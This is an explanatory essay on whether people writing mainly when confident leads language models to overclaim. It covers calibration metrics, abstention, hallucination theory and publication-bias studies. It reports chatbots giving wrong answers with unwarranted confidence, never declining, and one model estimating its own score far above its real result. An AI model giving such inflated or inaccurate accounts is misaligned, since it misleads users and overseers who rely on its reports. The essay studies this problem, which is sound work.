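# Does selective authorship in training text teach language models to overclaim?

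## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of text, most of it written by people. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and they sometimes give wrong answers in the same firm tone as right ones. Researchers have proposed several causes. One is that people may write mainly when they feel sure of something. If so, the training text leaves out most of people's doubt, ignorance and failure, and a model that learns from it may come to sound surer than it should.

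*Selective authorship* is people's tendency to write when they feel confident and stay silent otherwise. *Overclaiming* is saying more, or saying it more firmly, than one's chance of being right justifies. The hypothesis is that selective authorship in the training text causes the model to overclaim.

### From a silent reader to a confident model

Suppose someone asks on a public forum why their boiler loses pressure overnight, and a thousand people read the question. Of these, 950 don't know the answer and close the page. Fifty think they know, and six of them reply. The thread contains the question and six answers, but no record of the 950, because people rarely post "I don't know" in reply to a stranger. A model trained on threads like this learns from text in which an answer almost always follows a question, even though most people who read the question said nothing.

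Getting from that thread to an overconfident chatbot takes four links:

1. People write more when they feel confident.
2. The text that results shows less doubt than people have.
3. Models learn this from the text.
4. The habit survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Any of these four could be false while the others hold, and no study seems to have traced all of them from the people to the finished model.

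The first link is a claim about people, and it has obvious exceptions. People also write because a job or an exam requires it, or because they are in a bad mood, and the boiler's owner wrote because they didn't know something.

The second link can fail even where the first holds, since someone confident enough to reply may still hedge. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), a study of how models react to words of certainty and doubt, counted such words in the part of a public training corpus that comes from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. Phrases like "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 436 times per million words in answers, about twice the rate in questions (222). Some of this hedging was politeness. In a hand-coded sample, 25 uses of "I think" in answers softened an instruction or a correction. But the count can't settle whether the second link holds, because it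 leaves out readers who closed the page without posting. Even a thread made up entirely of tentative answers would omit the 950 people who had no answer.

The third and fourth links depend on how developers train a model, which they do in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model processes the text collection and adjusts its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token (a word or a piece of one) that actually comes next. This produces a *base model*, which continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer, more questions, or the rest of a forum page. In *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on demonstrations of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for completing tasks.

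A gap in the pretraining text does not necessarily carry over to the model. The corpus also contains diaries, surveys, novels and forum questions, and a model might learn from these how often people don't know something. A false statement from a base model is also not in itself evidence of selective authorship. Kalai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the statistical objective of pretraining leads to a model that makes errors even when the training text contains none. The proof had to account for trivial exceptions, such as a model that answers "I don't know" to everything.

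Post-training could erase the habit, leave it alone, or produce overclaiming independently of the corpus. Two rival explanations fall under the last possibility. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper by Kalai and colleagues, attributes persistent errors largely to scoring. If a test counts only right answers, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none, so developers who optimize for the score produce models that guess. The essay *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* suggests that post-training casts the model as an expert, and an expert would not say "whoops, I was wrong". If either account explains most of the overclaiming in today's assistants, the first three links could all be true but explain very little of it.

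### Calibration and abstention

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and models express doubt, gives the usual definition, under which a model is calibrated if a fraction $\hat{p}$ of the answers it gives with confidence $\hat{p}$ are correct. For example, about 45 of a hundred answers given with 45% confidence should be correct.

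Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort answers into bins and compare averages. The most common summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B$ the number of bins, $n_b$ the number of answers in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ their average confidence. Take an invented model that answers a hundred questions:

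| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| High | 50 | 0.94 | 37 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.13. On average, the model's confidence misses its accuracy by 13 percentage points.

ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If the model had got 24 of the 30 middle answers right, it would have been underconfident on them by ten points instead of overconfident by ten, but the ECE would still be 0.13. A study that reports only ECE therefore can't show overconfidence. That requires the signed gap, confidence minus accuracy, which falls from 0.13 to 0.07 in the altered example. A model can also easily get a low ECE without indicating which answers to trust. The model in the table got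 61 of its 100 answers right, so its ECE would have been zero if it had given every answer 61% confidence.

*Abstention* is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Abstentions need to be counted separately from right and wrong answers. OpenAI gives figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 24% right and 75% wrong. o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy across all questions, but it was right on about a quarter of the questions it answered, compared with nearly half for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

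### Four things that go by the name of overclaiming

Arguments about whether models are "overconfident" often run together several different faults.

**Miscalibrated token-level confidence.** Token-level confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. It is too high if, for example, answers with a probability of 90% are right less than 90% of the time. A researcher with access to the probabilities can check this even if the model's output doesn't mention certainty.

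**Overstated confidence in words.** Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in its answer, either as a number or through *epistemic markers*, which are words such as "perhaps" and "certainly" that weaken or strengthen a claim. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an extreme case from a study by the university's researchers. A version of Google's Gemini averaged less than one right answer out of 20 on one task and afterwards estimated its score at 14.40. Numbers like these are easier to grade than words, because people interpret the same word differently. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

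**Failure to abstain** means that the model answers when it should have declined. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined.

**Inflated beliefs about the world.** A model may overestimate a drug's effect, or how often experiments succeed, because disappointing results were never published. Its estimate of the effect can be wrong even if it hedges every sentence.

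In practice, a model can have some of these faults without the others. For example, a model might assign a probability of 10% to its best guess at a birthday and be right one time in ten on guesses of that kind. Its token-level confidence is then calibrated. But if it states the date without qualification, it overstates its confidence in words, and arguably it should have abstained.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) found roughly this pattern in small models in three languages, including classical Chinese. The study compared questions that resembled the training data with questions from outside it. The models' perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to the model, rose on the unfamiliar questions, so their internal probabilities reflected the difference. The study then drew 30 answers per prompt and counted phrases such as "not sure" and "perhaps".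 No model used these phrases significantly more often on the unfamiliar questions. How much a model hedged seemed to depend on the conventions of the writing in its corpus. Classical Chinese writing is full of courteous formulas like "This foolish minister does not know", while a model trained on Wikipedia's prose described time machines in the tone of an encyclopedia.

That result gives the third link modest support, since it suggests that models copy the way their training texts express doubt. However, the corpora differ in much besides hedging, and small models may be a poor guide to large ones. The result also shows why evidence about one fault need not apply to another. Finding well-calibrated token probabilities in a base model does not refute the claim that selective authorship makes models sound too sure, and counting missing hedges provides no evidence about effect sizes.

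### Two neighbouring ideas

*Reporting bias* is people's tendency to leave out the obvious. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used it to challenge a common assumption in work on extracting knowledge from text, that people write about things as often as those things happen. The standard example is the color of bananas. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found the phrase "green banana" 332% more often than "yellow banana" in Google's corpus of digitized books, because writers expect readers to assume that a banana is yellow. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) applies the same reasoning to image captions, whose writers keep them brief and so tend to leave out details such as how many objects a picture shows.

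Selective authorship leaves out what would-be authors are unsure of, whereas reporting bias leaves out what everybody is sure of. A model might fill one gap and not the other. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that larger models judge the typical colours of objects better than smaller ones. But the colour of bananas is written down somewhere, at least in books for toddlers, and it is less clear where the ignorance of 950 forum readers would be written down.

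*Author overconfidence*, the other related concept, occurs when people sincerely write things that are wrong. Selective authorship doesn't require it. Suppose all thousand readers of the boiler question judge their own knowledge perfectly, only those who are at least 80% sure reply, and the replies are right 90% of the time. The repliers' confident tone is justified, and the thread is far more accurate than a poll of all the readers would be. The problem arises when a model that knows less about boilers learns to write the way the repliers do.

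The post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, describes the mechanism. Behavior cloning means training a system to imitate demonstrations. When the demonstrator knows something the system can't see, the system has to guess it, but acts as confidently as the demonstrator who observed it. Conversely, a system that knows more than its demonstrator will act with too little confidence. Imitation would produce overconfidence even if everyone wrote, as long as the writers knew more than the model. Selective authorship would make the overconfidence worse by selecting the readers who know most, at least in their own judgment.

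Fact-checking the corpus would help against author overconfidence, because the text in that case is wrong. It would not help with the boiler thread, where nine in ten replies are right and the problem is that the thread leaves out everyone who didn't reply.

### Who has made the claim

The general form of the hypothesis circulates mostly in social media threads and talks. The usual wording is that people rarely write down a question followed by "I don't know"; they keep working until they have an answer, and then write that. Another version places the selection in post-training, where the people who write demonstration answers for AI companies either know the answer or look it up, so their demonstrations also contain few admissions of ignorance. If that version is right, the assistant would overclaim even if the pretraining text played no part.

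The clearest attributed statement of the claim comes from two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). Sawhney had used GPT-5 Pro to help solve a Paul Erdős problem about sets of whole numbers, and the model supplied a key idea but made many errors in carrying it out. The two later wrote that current models often miss "obvious" examples that block a line of attack and are "overly confident in the power of existing methods". They found this unsurprising, because mathematicians do not systematically record why a problem is out of reach or why the natural strategy fails. This is expert testimony about a 2025 model, and they did not test whether the gap in the literature caused these faults.

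Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, makes the parallel claim about empirical science, that a model trained on journals full of positive results will treat most experiments as successful and may misjudge which lines of research are viable. The paper is conceptual and reports no data. It proposes an experiment in which models would estimate finished clinical trials' chances of success from what was known when the trials began.

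Both statements concern inflated beliefs about the world, but they differ from the forum case in why people don't write. The forum reader stays silent out of doubt. A mathematician may be certain that a method fails, or a scientist that a treatment does nothing, and still not publish because the result is negative. A corpus could therefore lack most failures even if confidence had no effect on who writes.

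## What theory predicts for a model trained on selectively written text

Survey researchers often have to guess how people who skipped a question would have answered it. They usually start with the statistician Donald Rubin's 1976 classification, which sorts missing data by why it is missing. The classification also applies to text if we treat each person who reads a question as a record, and the reply they would give if pressed as an entry that may be blank.

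Replies are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) if everyone is equally likely to write. A server fault that deletes a random tenth of a forum's posts has the same effect. Replies are *missing at random* (MAR) if the chance of writing depends only on recorded facts, such as occupation. For example, programmers might reply more often than plumbers, while the programmers who write know and doubt as much as those who don't. Replies are *missing not at random* (MNAR) if the chance of writing depends on what the reply would have said, even among people with the same recorded facts. Selective authorship makes replies MNAR because the doubt that keeps people quiet is what they would have expressed.

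### When a model can ignore the gap

Let $x$ be the context of a reply (the question, the forum, the date), $y$ the reply a reader has in mind, and $\pi(x,y)$ the *propensity to write*, meaning the probability that such a reader posts it. The replies that reach the page then follow

$$p(y\mid x,\text{written})=p(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(x,y)}{\mathbb{E}[\pi(x,Y)\mid x]}.$$

If readers with a certain reply in mind write twice as often as the average reader, that reply is twice as common in the text as among the readers. If the propensity to write doesn't vary with the reply $y$ once $x$ is fixed, the fraction equals one and each reply is as common in the text as among the readers. Statisticians call such selection *ignorable*.

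*Flow Matching with Missing Data* (Khan, Nahim and Ju, 2026) derives the same fraction for generative models, which learn to produce new examples like their training data. This result implies that MAR is not always enough. Suppose a clinic orders a second blood test only when the first looks bad. The second results are missing at random, because the first result, which is on file, explains every gap. But if a model learns to guess the first result from the second using only patients who have both, its training data will contain far too many bad first results. Language models train in a similar way, by predicting the next words from the previous ones. To avoid this bias, whatever determines who writes has to be visible in the context before the reply begins.

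Sometimes it is. He, Wang and Li (2025), in *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic*, simulate a drug trial that admits severely ill patients with a probability of 70% and mildly ill ones with a probability of 30%. Results pooled over the whole trial lean toward the severely ill. Within each level of severity, though, the patients in the trial resemble those outside it, so an analyst can weight the two sets of results by how common each level is in the population and get the right answer. The general condition is that selection and outcome are independent once certain measured variables $z$ are fixed:

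$$P(y)=\sum_z P(y\mid z,\text{selected})\,P(z).$$

For text, the venue could serve the same role as severity. Everyone in an oral exam has to say something, so the transcripts show much of what the examinees don't know. If a corpus contains both exam transcripts and forum threads, a model that can tell them apart from context can learn the pattern in each separately. This helps if the model then treats a user's question like an examiner's. It doesn't remove the selection within forum threads, where the people who write still differ from those who don't.

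Information about the author would help more, but most of it never reaches the model. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the attributes of the people who wrote a text usually lie outside it and go unmeasured. A model also loses some of what the text does contain when it turns words into numbers. They study what happens when a model moves from one collection of text to another, and they bound the error that remains after adjusting for everything the model can observe:

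$$|\text{bias}|\le \rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

$C_Y$ measures how much the hidden variables add to predicting the outcome, $C_D$ how much they add to explaining the difference between the two collections, and $\rho$ how closely those two effects are correlated. The remaining terms, $\sigma$ and $\nu$, come from the data. The bound is zero if the hidden variables matter only for the outcome or only for the selection.

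With selective authorship, one collection is what people wrote and the other is what they would have written if everyone had to answer. Confidence plausibly matters for both $C_Y$ and $C_D$, since it predicts who is right and who posts. Nobody can determine either quantity from the text alone, so we can't tell from the corpus whether conditioning on topic and venue shrinks the problem by a lot or by very little.

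### A thousand readers

In a hypothetical example, a thousand people read a question. Half are 95% likely to be right and half are 55% likely, and all of them judge their own chances correctly. 40% of the first group and 4% of the second write an answer.

| Readers | Number | Chance of being right | Share who write | Answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 500 | 95% | 40% | 200 | 190 |
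| Doubtful | 500 | 55% | 4% | 20 | 11 |
| All | 1,000 | 75% | 22% | 220 | 201 |

Of the 220 answers in the text, 201 are right, or 91%. Had everyone answered, 75% would have been right. Selection by well-calibrated authors therefore makes text more accurate, which is a real benefit to anyone who trains a model on it. The size of the gain depends on how strongly the propensity to write and the chance of being right (call it $a$) move together:

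$$\text{accuracy of text}-\text{accuracy of readers}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\pi,a)}{\mathbb{E}[\pi]}=\frac{0.036}{0.22}\approx 0.16.$$

Nobody in this example has overclaimed. The 220 authors were on average 91% sure, and 91% of them were right.

Suppose instead that the doubtful half are overconfident and feel as sure as the others, so that 40% of each group writes. The thread then has 400 answers, of which 300 are right. Accuracy returns to 75% because people who are more likely to be right are no longer more likely to write, but all 400 answers sound certain. In principle, a fact-checker could tell the two situations apart by how often the firm answers are right. A rate of 91% would suggest that unsure people kept quiet, while 75% would suggest that they didn't know they should be unsure. Real threads presumably mix the two, and then a fact-checker can't infer the amount of selection from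 the text's accuracy, because selection raises accuracy and overconfidence lowers it.

### Copying the rate of "I don't know"

If five of the silent doubters in the example with well-calibrated authors had posted "I don't know", the thread would have 225 replies. About 2% of those replies would be "I don't know", even though half the readers were unsure.

Pretraining pushes a model to match that 2%. It minimizes the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. If we count only the choice between giving an answer and admitting ignorance, a model that assigns admissions a 2.2% probability has an average loss of 0.11 on these replies. A model that assigned them a 50% probability, in line with how many readers were unsure, would have a much worse loss of 0.69.

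If the first model applies the assertion rate from its training text to every question, it asserts an answer 98% of the time, even on questions where its best guess has a 20% chance of being right. Its token-level confidence can still be calibrated, as it can when a model guesses a birthday without hedging.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a related pattern in a model trained on biographies of invented people. For people absent from its training data, the model still gave details, which were wrong, but its probabilities showed less confidence in them than in details about people it had seen.

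A real model wouldn't copy one rate everywhere, because it can learn which questions draw admissions of ignorance. Suppose readers who know an answer always post it at a rate of 40%, and readers who don't know post "I don't know" at a rate of 1%, as in the example. (This leaves out the twenty doubtful readers who answered anyway.) As a question gets harder, admissions become more common among the replies:

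| Readers who don't know | Replies that say so |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 71% |

A model that learned this pattern would correctly abstain more on harder questions, but it would abstain too rarely at every level of difficulty. The odds of an admission in the text are the odds of ignorance among readers divided by 40, the ratio of the two writing rates. If that ratio were the same everywhere, multiplying the odds by 40 would correct the bias, and estimators that correct for selection build on this idea. But the ratio surely varies. A person who can't answer a colleague's email will probably say so, but can ignore a stranger's post without consequence. If the ratio differs between topics, the text can even contain more admissions on an easy topic, where people reply out of politeness, than on a hard one, where they leave without replying.

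Theory predicts that a model that isn't sensitive to the question will rarely abstain, regardless of difficulty, while one that is will abstain more on harder questions but still less often than people don't know the answer. A base model that abstained as often as people don't know the answer would count against both predictions, unless its corpus had plenty of text in which people had to respond whether or not they knew.

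### Why the probabilities can stay calibrated

Theory gives good reason to expect a base model's token-level confidence to be calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) groups answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's confidence in an answer is the total probability of all the ways of phrasing it. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on questions where this confidence is 70%. A simple change, shifting some probability away from the favored answer whenever confidence is 70%, would lower the loss by about 0.02 per question. That gain is small but systematic, and pretraining optimizes over an enormous number of examples, so it is unlikely to miss improvements of this kind.

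Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such reshuffling of its confidence lowers the loss. The rest of their argument is partly conjecture. They assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn, and they argue that the reshuffling is easy only if the model can predict, before its first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. This seems plausible for the capital of France, but it fails for a long calculation, where the answer emerges only from the working. The theory therefore does not predict calibration when a model reasons step by step, or after reinforcement learning, which optimizes a reward instead of the cross-entropy loss. Measurements on base models mostly agree with the theory.

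In theory, a model becomes calibrated to the replies in its training text, which can differ from the truth. Suppose every question of some type drew 100 replies, of which 91 were right and nine gave the same wrong answer. A model that matched the text would put 91% on the majority answer, which is always right, so it would be underconfident. In the earlier example with overconfident authors, it would put about 75% on the majority answer, even though each of the 400 authors sounded certain. Disagreement between authors can reveal doubt that no single author expressed, so a model can sound certain even when its token-level confidence is fairly modest.

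Selection is a bigger problem for questions that nobody answered. Nakkiran and colleagues have to assume that the questions used to test a model resemble a reasonably large part of its training text. If a thousand people read a question and none of them reply, there is no reply to compute a loss on, so pretraining never penalizes the model for being overconfident in its answer to that question. Calibration might generalize from similar questions that people did answer, but the theory doesn't guarantee this, and the questions people avoid are probably harder. If selective authorship distorts token-level confidence, and not only the model's tone and willingness to abstain, the distortion should be largest on unanswered questions.

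### Authors who knew more than the model

Half of the thousand readers were confident, and they wrote 200 of the 220 answers. Anyone who finds an answer in the thread can therefore infer that its author probably had good grounds for it, but this inference fails when a model produced the answer.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues reduce the problem to two boxes in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert learns which is which and opens the box with the prize. A model observes many rounds, but it sees only which box the expert opens and what is inside. From these data it correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

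Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks box 1 with a probability of one half, as it should. Then it treats its own choice the way it would treat the expert's. In the data, an opened box 1 meant that the prize was in box 1, so the model predicts a prize with certainty. The real chance is still 50%. In the notation of causal inference, where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action taken without the expert's knowledge,

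$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=1,\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\tfrac12.$$

Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a *self-delusion*. The model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated when the expert plays but badly wrong when the model plays.

The same thing can happen within a paragraph. A heating engineer who writes "The expansion vessel has lost its charge" has usually checked, and goes on to explain how to recharge it. A model might generate the same sentence when that diagnosis is only one of four or five possibilities. It then continues as the engineer would, with instructions. The model's probabilities were calibrated when it generated the diagnosis, but it writes the rest as if the diagnosis were established.

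This resolves an apparent conflict with the post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, whose title seems to contradict the theory of calibrated base models. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* rests on a line of algebra. If $z$ is what the author knew and the model can't observe, the model's distribution over actions or answers is

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_z p(a\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x).$$

Sampling from this sum amounts to guessing $z$ and acting on the guess. The probabilities on the left can be perfectly calibrated even if every individual sample looks like the work of an informed person. According to the post, the imitator will also ask for information only as often as the demonstrator did, which is too seldom if the imitator knows less. The hidden information doesn't have to be a fact about the world. For example, an author who is better at mental arithmetic than the imitator uses a calculator less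 often than the imitator should.

In the thousand-reader example, selective authorship worsens this problem because informed people make up 50% of readers but 91% of those who answer. Ortega and colleagues note that the delusion is reduced when the context contains enough detail to reveal what the expert knew. They also show that a system can learn to treat its own outputs differently from its observations if its training signals make the distinction.

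In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman applied similar reasoning to post-training. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he described supervised fine-tuning (further training on demonstration answers) as teaching a model how to use facts it already has. His example was the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?", with the correct answer, *Solo*. If the model learned that fact in pretraining, the demonstration teaches it to report what it knows. Otherwise, the model learns to name a film without knowing the answer. The people who write demonstrations can't tell which of these they are teaching. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) describes the reverse case, in which an annotator who doesn't know the answer writes "I don't know" and thereby trains the model to withhold something it learned.

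The argument is relevant here because every demonstration in it is true. It depends on the gap between what the annotator knows and what the model has learned, which widens if annotators must look up anything they don't know.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates the argument and notes that the harm depends on the model generalizing. A model could respond to the *Solo* example by memorizing one film title, which is harmless, or it could learn to answer questions of this type whether or not it has the answer. Goldberg concludes that developers need reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and gets low scores for invented ones.

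In the comments on the post, one reader doubted that the argument holds when fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, since the model may then learn the new fact. Another cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, where supervised models made things up less often than both base models and models after reinforcement learning. A third replied that the figure pooled models of different sizes, and that the supervised models' advantage over one of the reinforcement-learning versions held only for the largest size. These objections seem serious to me only because the theory doesn't predict how often a model memorizes and how often it generalizes.

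*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) investigated that question by varying the share of unfamiliar facts in the fine-tuning data.

### Errors from error-free text

A base model can produce plausible false statements, called *hallucinations*, even without selective authorship. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) show this for a training corpus that contains no errors and for facts that follow no pattern, such as who had a tuna sandwich where last Tuesday.

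Their argument uses an old result about sampling, the *Good–Turing estimate*. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If half of all posts about lunch report a lunch that appears only once in the corpus, then about half of future posts will report a lunch that isn't in the corpus yet. A calibrated model has to give these unseen lunches about the right total probability, which is one half. It can't tell the real ones from the vastly more numerous lunches that never happened, so nearly everything it generates with that half of its probability is false. In symbols,

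$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{share of facts seen once}-\text{miscalibration}-\text{small terms}.$$

The bound explains less about other kinds of error. Article titles tend to appear many times, in reference lists and on their authors' web pages, so the bound gives no reason to expect a model to invent them. It also doesn't apply to arithmetic, where a rule determines the answer.

In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define *innovation* as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. In their framework, a model that hallucinates must innovate, and one that innovates will hallucinate with high probability. As long as a model produces new statements, therefore, neither poor calibration nor more training data alone can eliminate its hallucinations.

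Das and Srivastava also make explicit that the framework defines a "fact" as anything that occurs in the distribution the corpus came from, which limits what it can show about unwritten text. A true statement that nobody would ever write counts as a hallucination. The Good–Turing estimate has the same limit, since it measures how much of what people write has yet to appear in the corpus and excludes what they never write.

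The 2025 paper by OpenAI's Kalai and colleagues extends the result to questions and answers. It starts from the idea that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements from the training distribution and half of errors drawn at random from the set $\mathcal{E}$ of all plausible errors. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and invalid otherwise. With $\mathcal{V}$ for the set of valid statements, the theorem is

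$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between how often training statements and the model's own statements clear the threshold.

The reasoning behind it is short. The model can fail the test in two ways:

1. It labels an error valid. Each such error has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so if the model mislabels a tenth of all errors, it generates those errors at least a tenth of the time.
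2. It labels a valid statement invalid. If a tenth of the training distribution falls below the threshold, then, up to $\delta$, a tenth of the model's own output does too. Valid statements can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that output, because each has a probability of no more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest consists of errors.

Adding the two gives the bound, with the factor of two because each kind of statement makes up half the test.

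For example, a question about someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is tiny. No pattern links names to dates, so a model can't classify birthdays it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate is at least roughly the *singleton rate*, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts a term that shrinks slowly as the data grow and is about 1.5 percentage points with a hundred million examples. As with calibration generally, the term $\delta$ should be small after pretraining, because otherwise rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would lower the loss.

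In this theoretical model, the training text already includes "I don't know". A reply to question $c$ gives the right answer with probability $\alpha_c$ and admits ignorance with probability $1-\alpha_c$. A language model trained on this text still makes errors. This rules out the simplest version of the selective authorship hypothesis, that models would stop making things up if people wrote down what they didn't know.

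But the size of the bound depends on $\alpha_c$, which selective authorship would help determine. Suppose every question in a corpus concerns an arbitrary fact and appears once. The singleton rate is then the share of replies that give an answer. With five admissions of ignorance in 225 replies, this share is 98%, and a calibrated model that faces new questions of the same kind will be wrong about 98% of the time. If half the replies had admitted ignorance, it would be wrong about half the time and would abstain on the rest. More admissions of ignorance in the corpus would not teach the model any birthdays, but it would make fewer false statements about them.

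Kalai and Vempala's theorem explains why a model lacks the facts, and a footnote explains why its output doesn't acknowledge this. A sentence could always avoid being false by ending "actually never mind, I have no idea", but a model is unlikely to produce that ending when its training data have no such retractions.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

The rival explanation is that false statements survive post-training because tests reward a guess over "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit.

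They propose that tests state a confidence target $t$ in their instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. Take the model with a 20% best guess. Under ordinary scoring it expects 0.2 points for answering. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and it expects to lose 0.6. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine.

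The mathematics is correct, but it shows only what a model would do if training optimized it for such scores. How far it explains any particular assistant depends on how its developer trained it and chose between versions. Developers can use rewards that penalize wrong answers.

Scoring and selective authorship may also reinforce each other. Goldberg observes that reinforcement learning can't encourage "I don't know" in a model that never produces it. Suppose a developer samples a batch of 16 answers to each question and rewards honest abstention. If the base model abstains 2.2% of the time, about 30% of the batches will contain an abstention to reward. If it abstains one time in ten thousand, almost none will. Goldberg suggests first demonstrating abstentions through supervised training. This would make up for their absence from the corpus, but it risks teaching the model to abstain too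 often.

If the corpus is mainly responsible for overclaiming, base models should already abstain too rarely before anyone scores their answers, and adding written admissions of ignorance to the pretraining text should lastingly increase abstention. If scoring is mainly responsible, abstention should become rarer during post-training and more common again when developers change the reward but not the corpus.

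## Do people write mainly when they feel confident?

To test whether confident people write more, researchers need some record of the people who stayed silent, and almost none exists for the internet. Forums, for example, have no record of how sure readers were when they left without posting. Science is the best exception, because funders keep lists of the studies they have paid for, and researchers can check which of those studies became papers.

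### Studies that nobody wrote up

Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS) is an American program that runs survey experiments for researchers who win a competition for places. A typical experiment might test whether a change in the wording of a question changes the answers. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, traced 221 experiments that TESS ran between 2002 and 2012. They looked for papers online and emailed the authors of more than 100 studies that seemed to have vanished. Then they sorted the results. A *strong* result supported all or most of the authors' hypotheses, a *null* result supported few or none of them, and the rest were *mixed*. (More generally, a null result is a finding of no detectable effect.)

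Researchers had not written up 65% of the null results, compared with 12% of the mixed ones and 4% of the strong ones. A researcher with a strong result was 2.7 times as likely to write a paper as one with a null result. Poor study quality doesn't seem to explain the gap, because every proposal had passed peer review and TESS required samples large enough to detect the expected effects. The gap also remained when Franco and colleagues adjusted for the researchers' publication records, their discipline and the date of the study.

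*Knowledge Production Processes* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2023) surveyed people who had applied to TESS between late 2012 and early 2018. Among the 107 funded projects it covered, researchers had written no paper for 28% of those without a statistically significant result (one that chance alone would rarely produce) for their main hypothesis, compared with 8% of those with one. Among another 268 projects that went ahead after TESS turned them down, usually with cheaper samples, the figures were 41% and 13%.

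The counts for TESS's own projects show where null results drop out:

| Share of studies with null results | Franco and colleagues, 2002–2012 | Moniz and colleagues, 2012–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzed | 22% (48 of 221) | 43% (46 of 107) |
| Written up | 10% (17 of 176) | 37% (33 of 89) |
| Submitted to a journal | no figure | 32% (26 of 82) |
| Published | 9% (10 of 106) | 31% (21 of 67) |

In the earlier period, the share of null results fell by more than half at the writing stage and then barely changed. In the later period, it fell as authors decided what to write and submit. Journals then accepted 81% of the papers without significant results and 82% of those with them. These similar rates don't prove that editors are neutral, because authors may have submitted only the null results they thought had a chance of acceptance.

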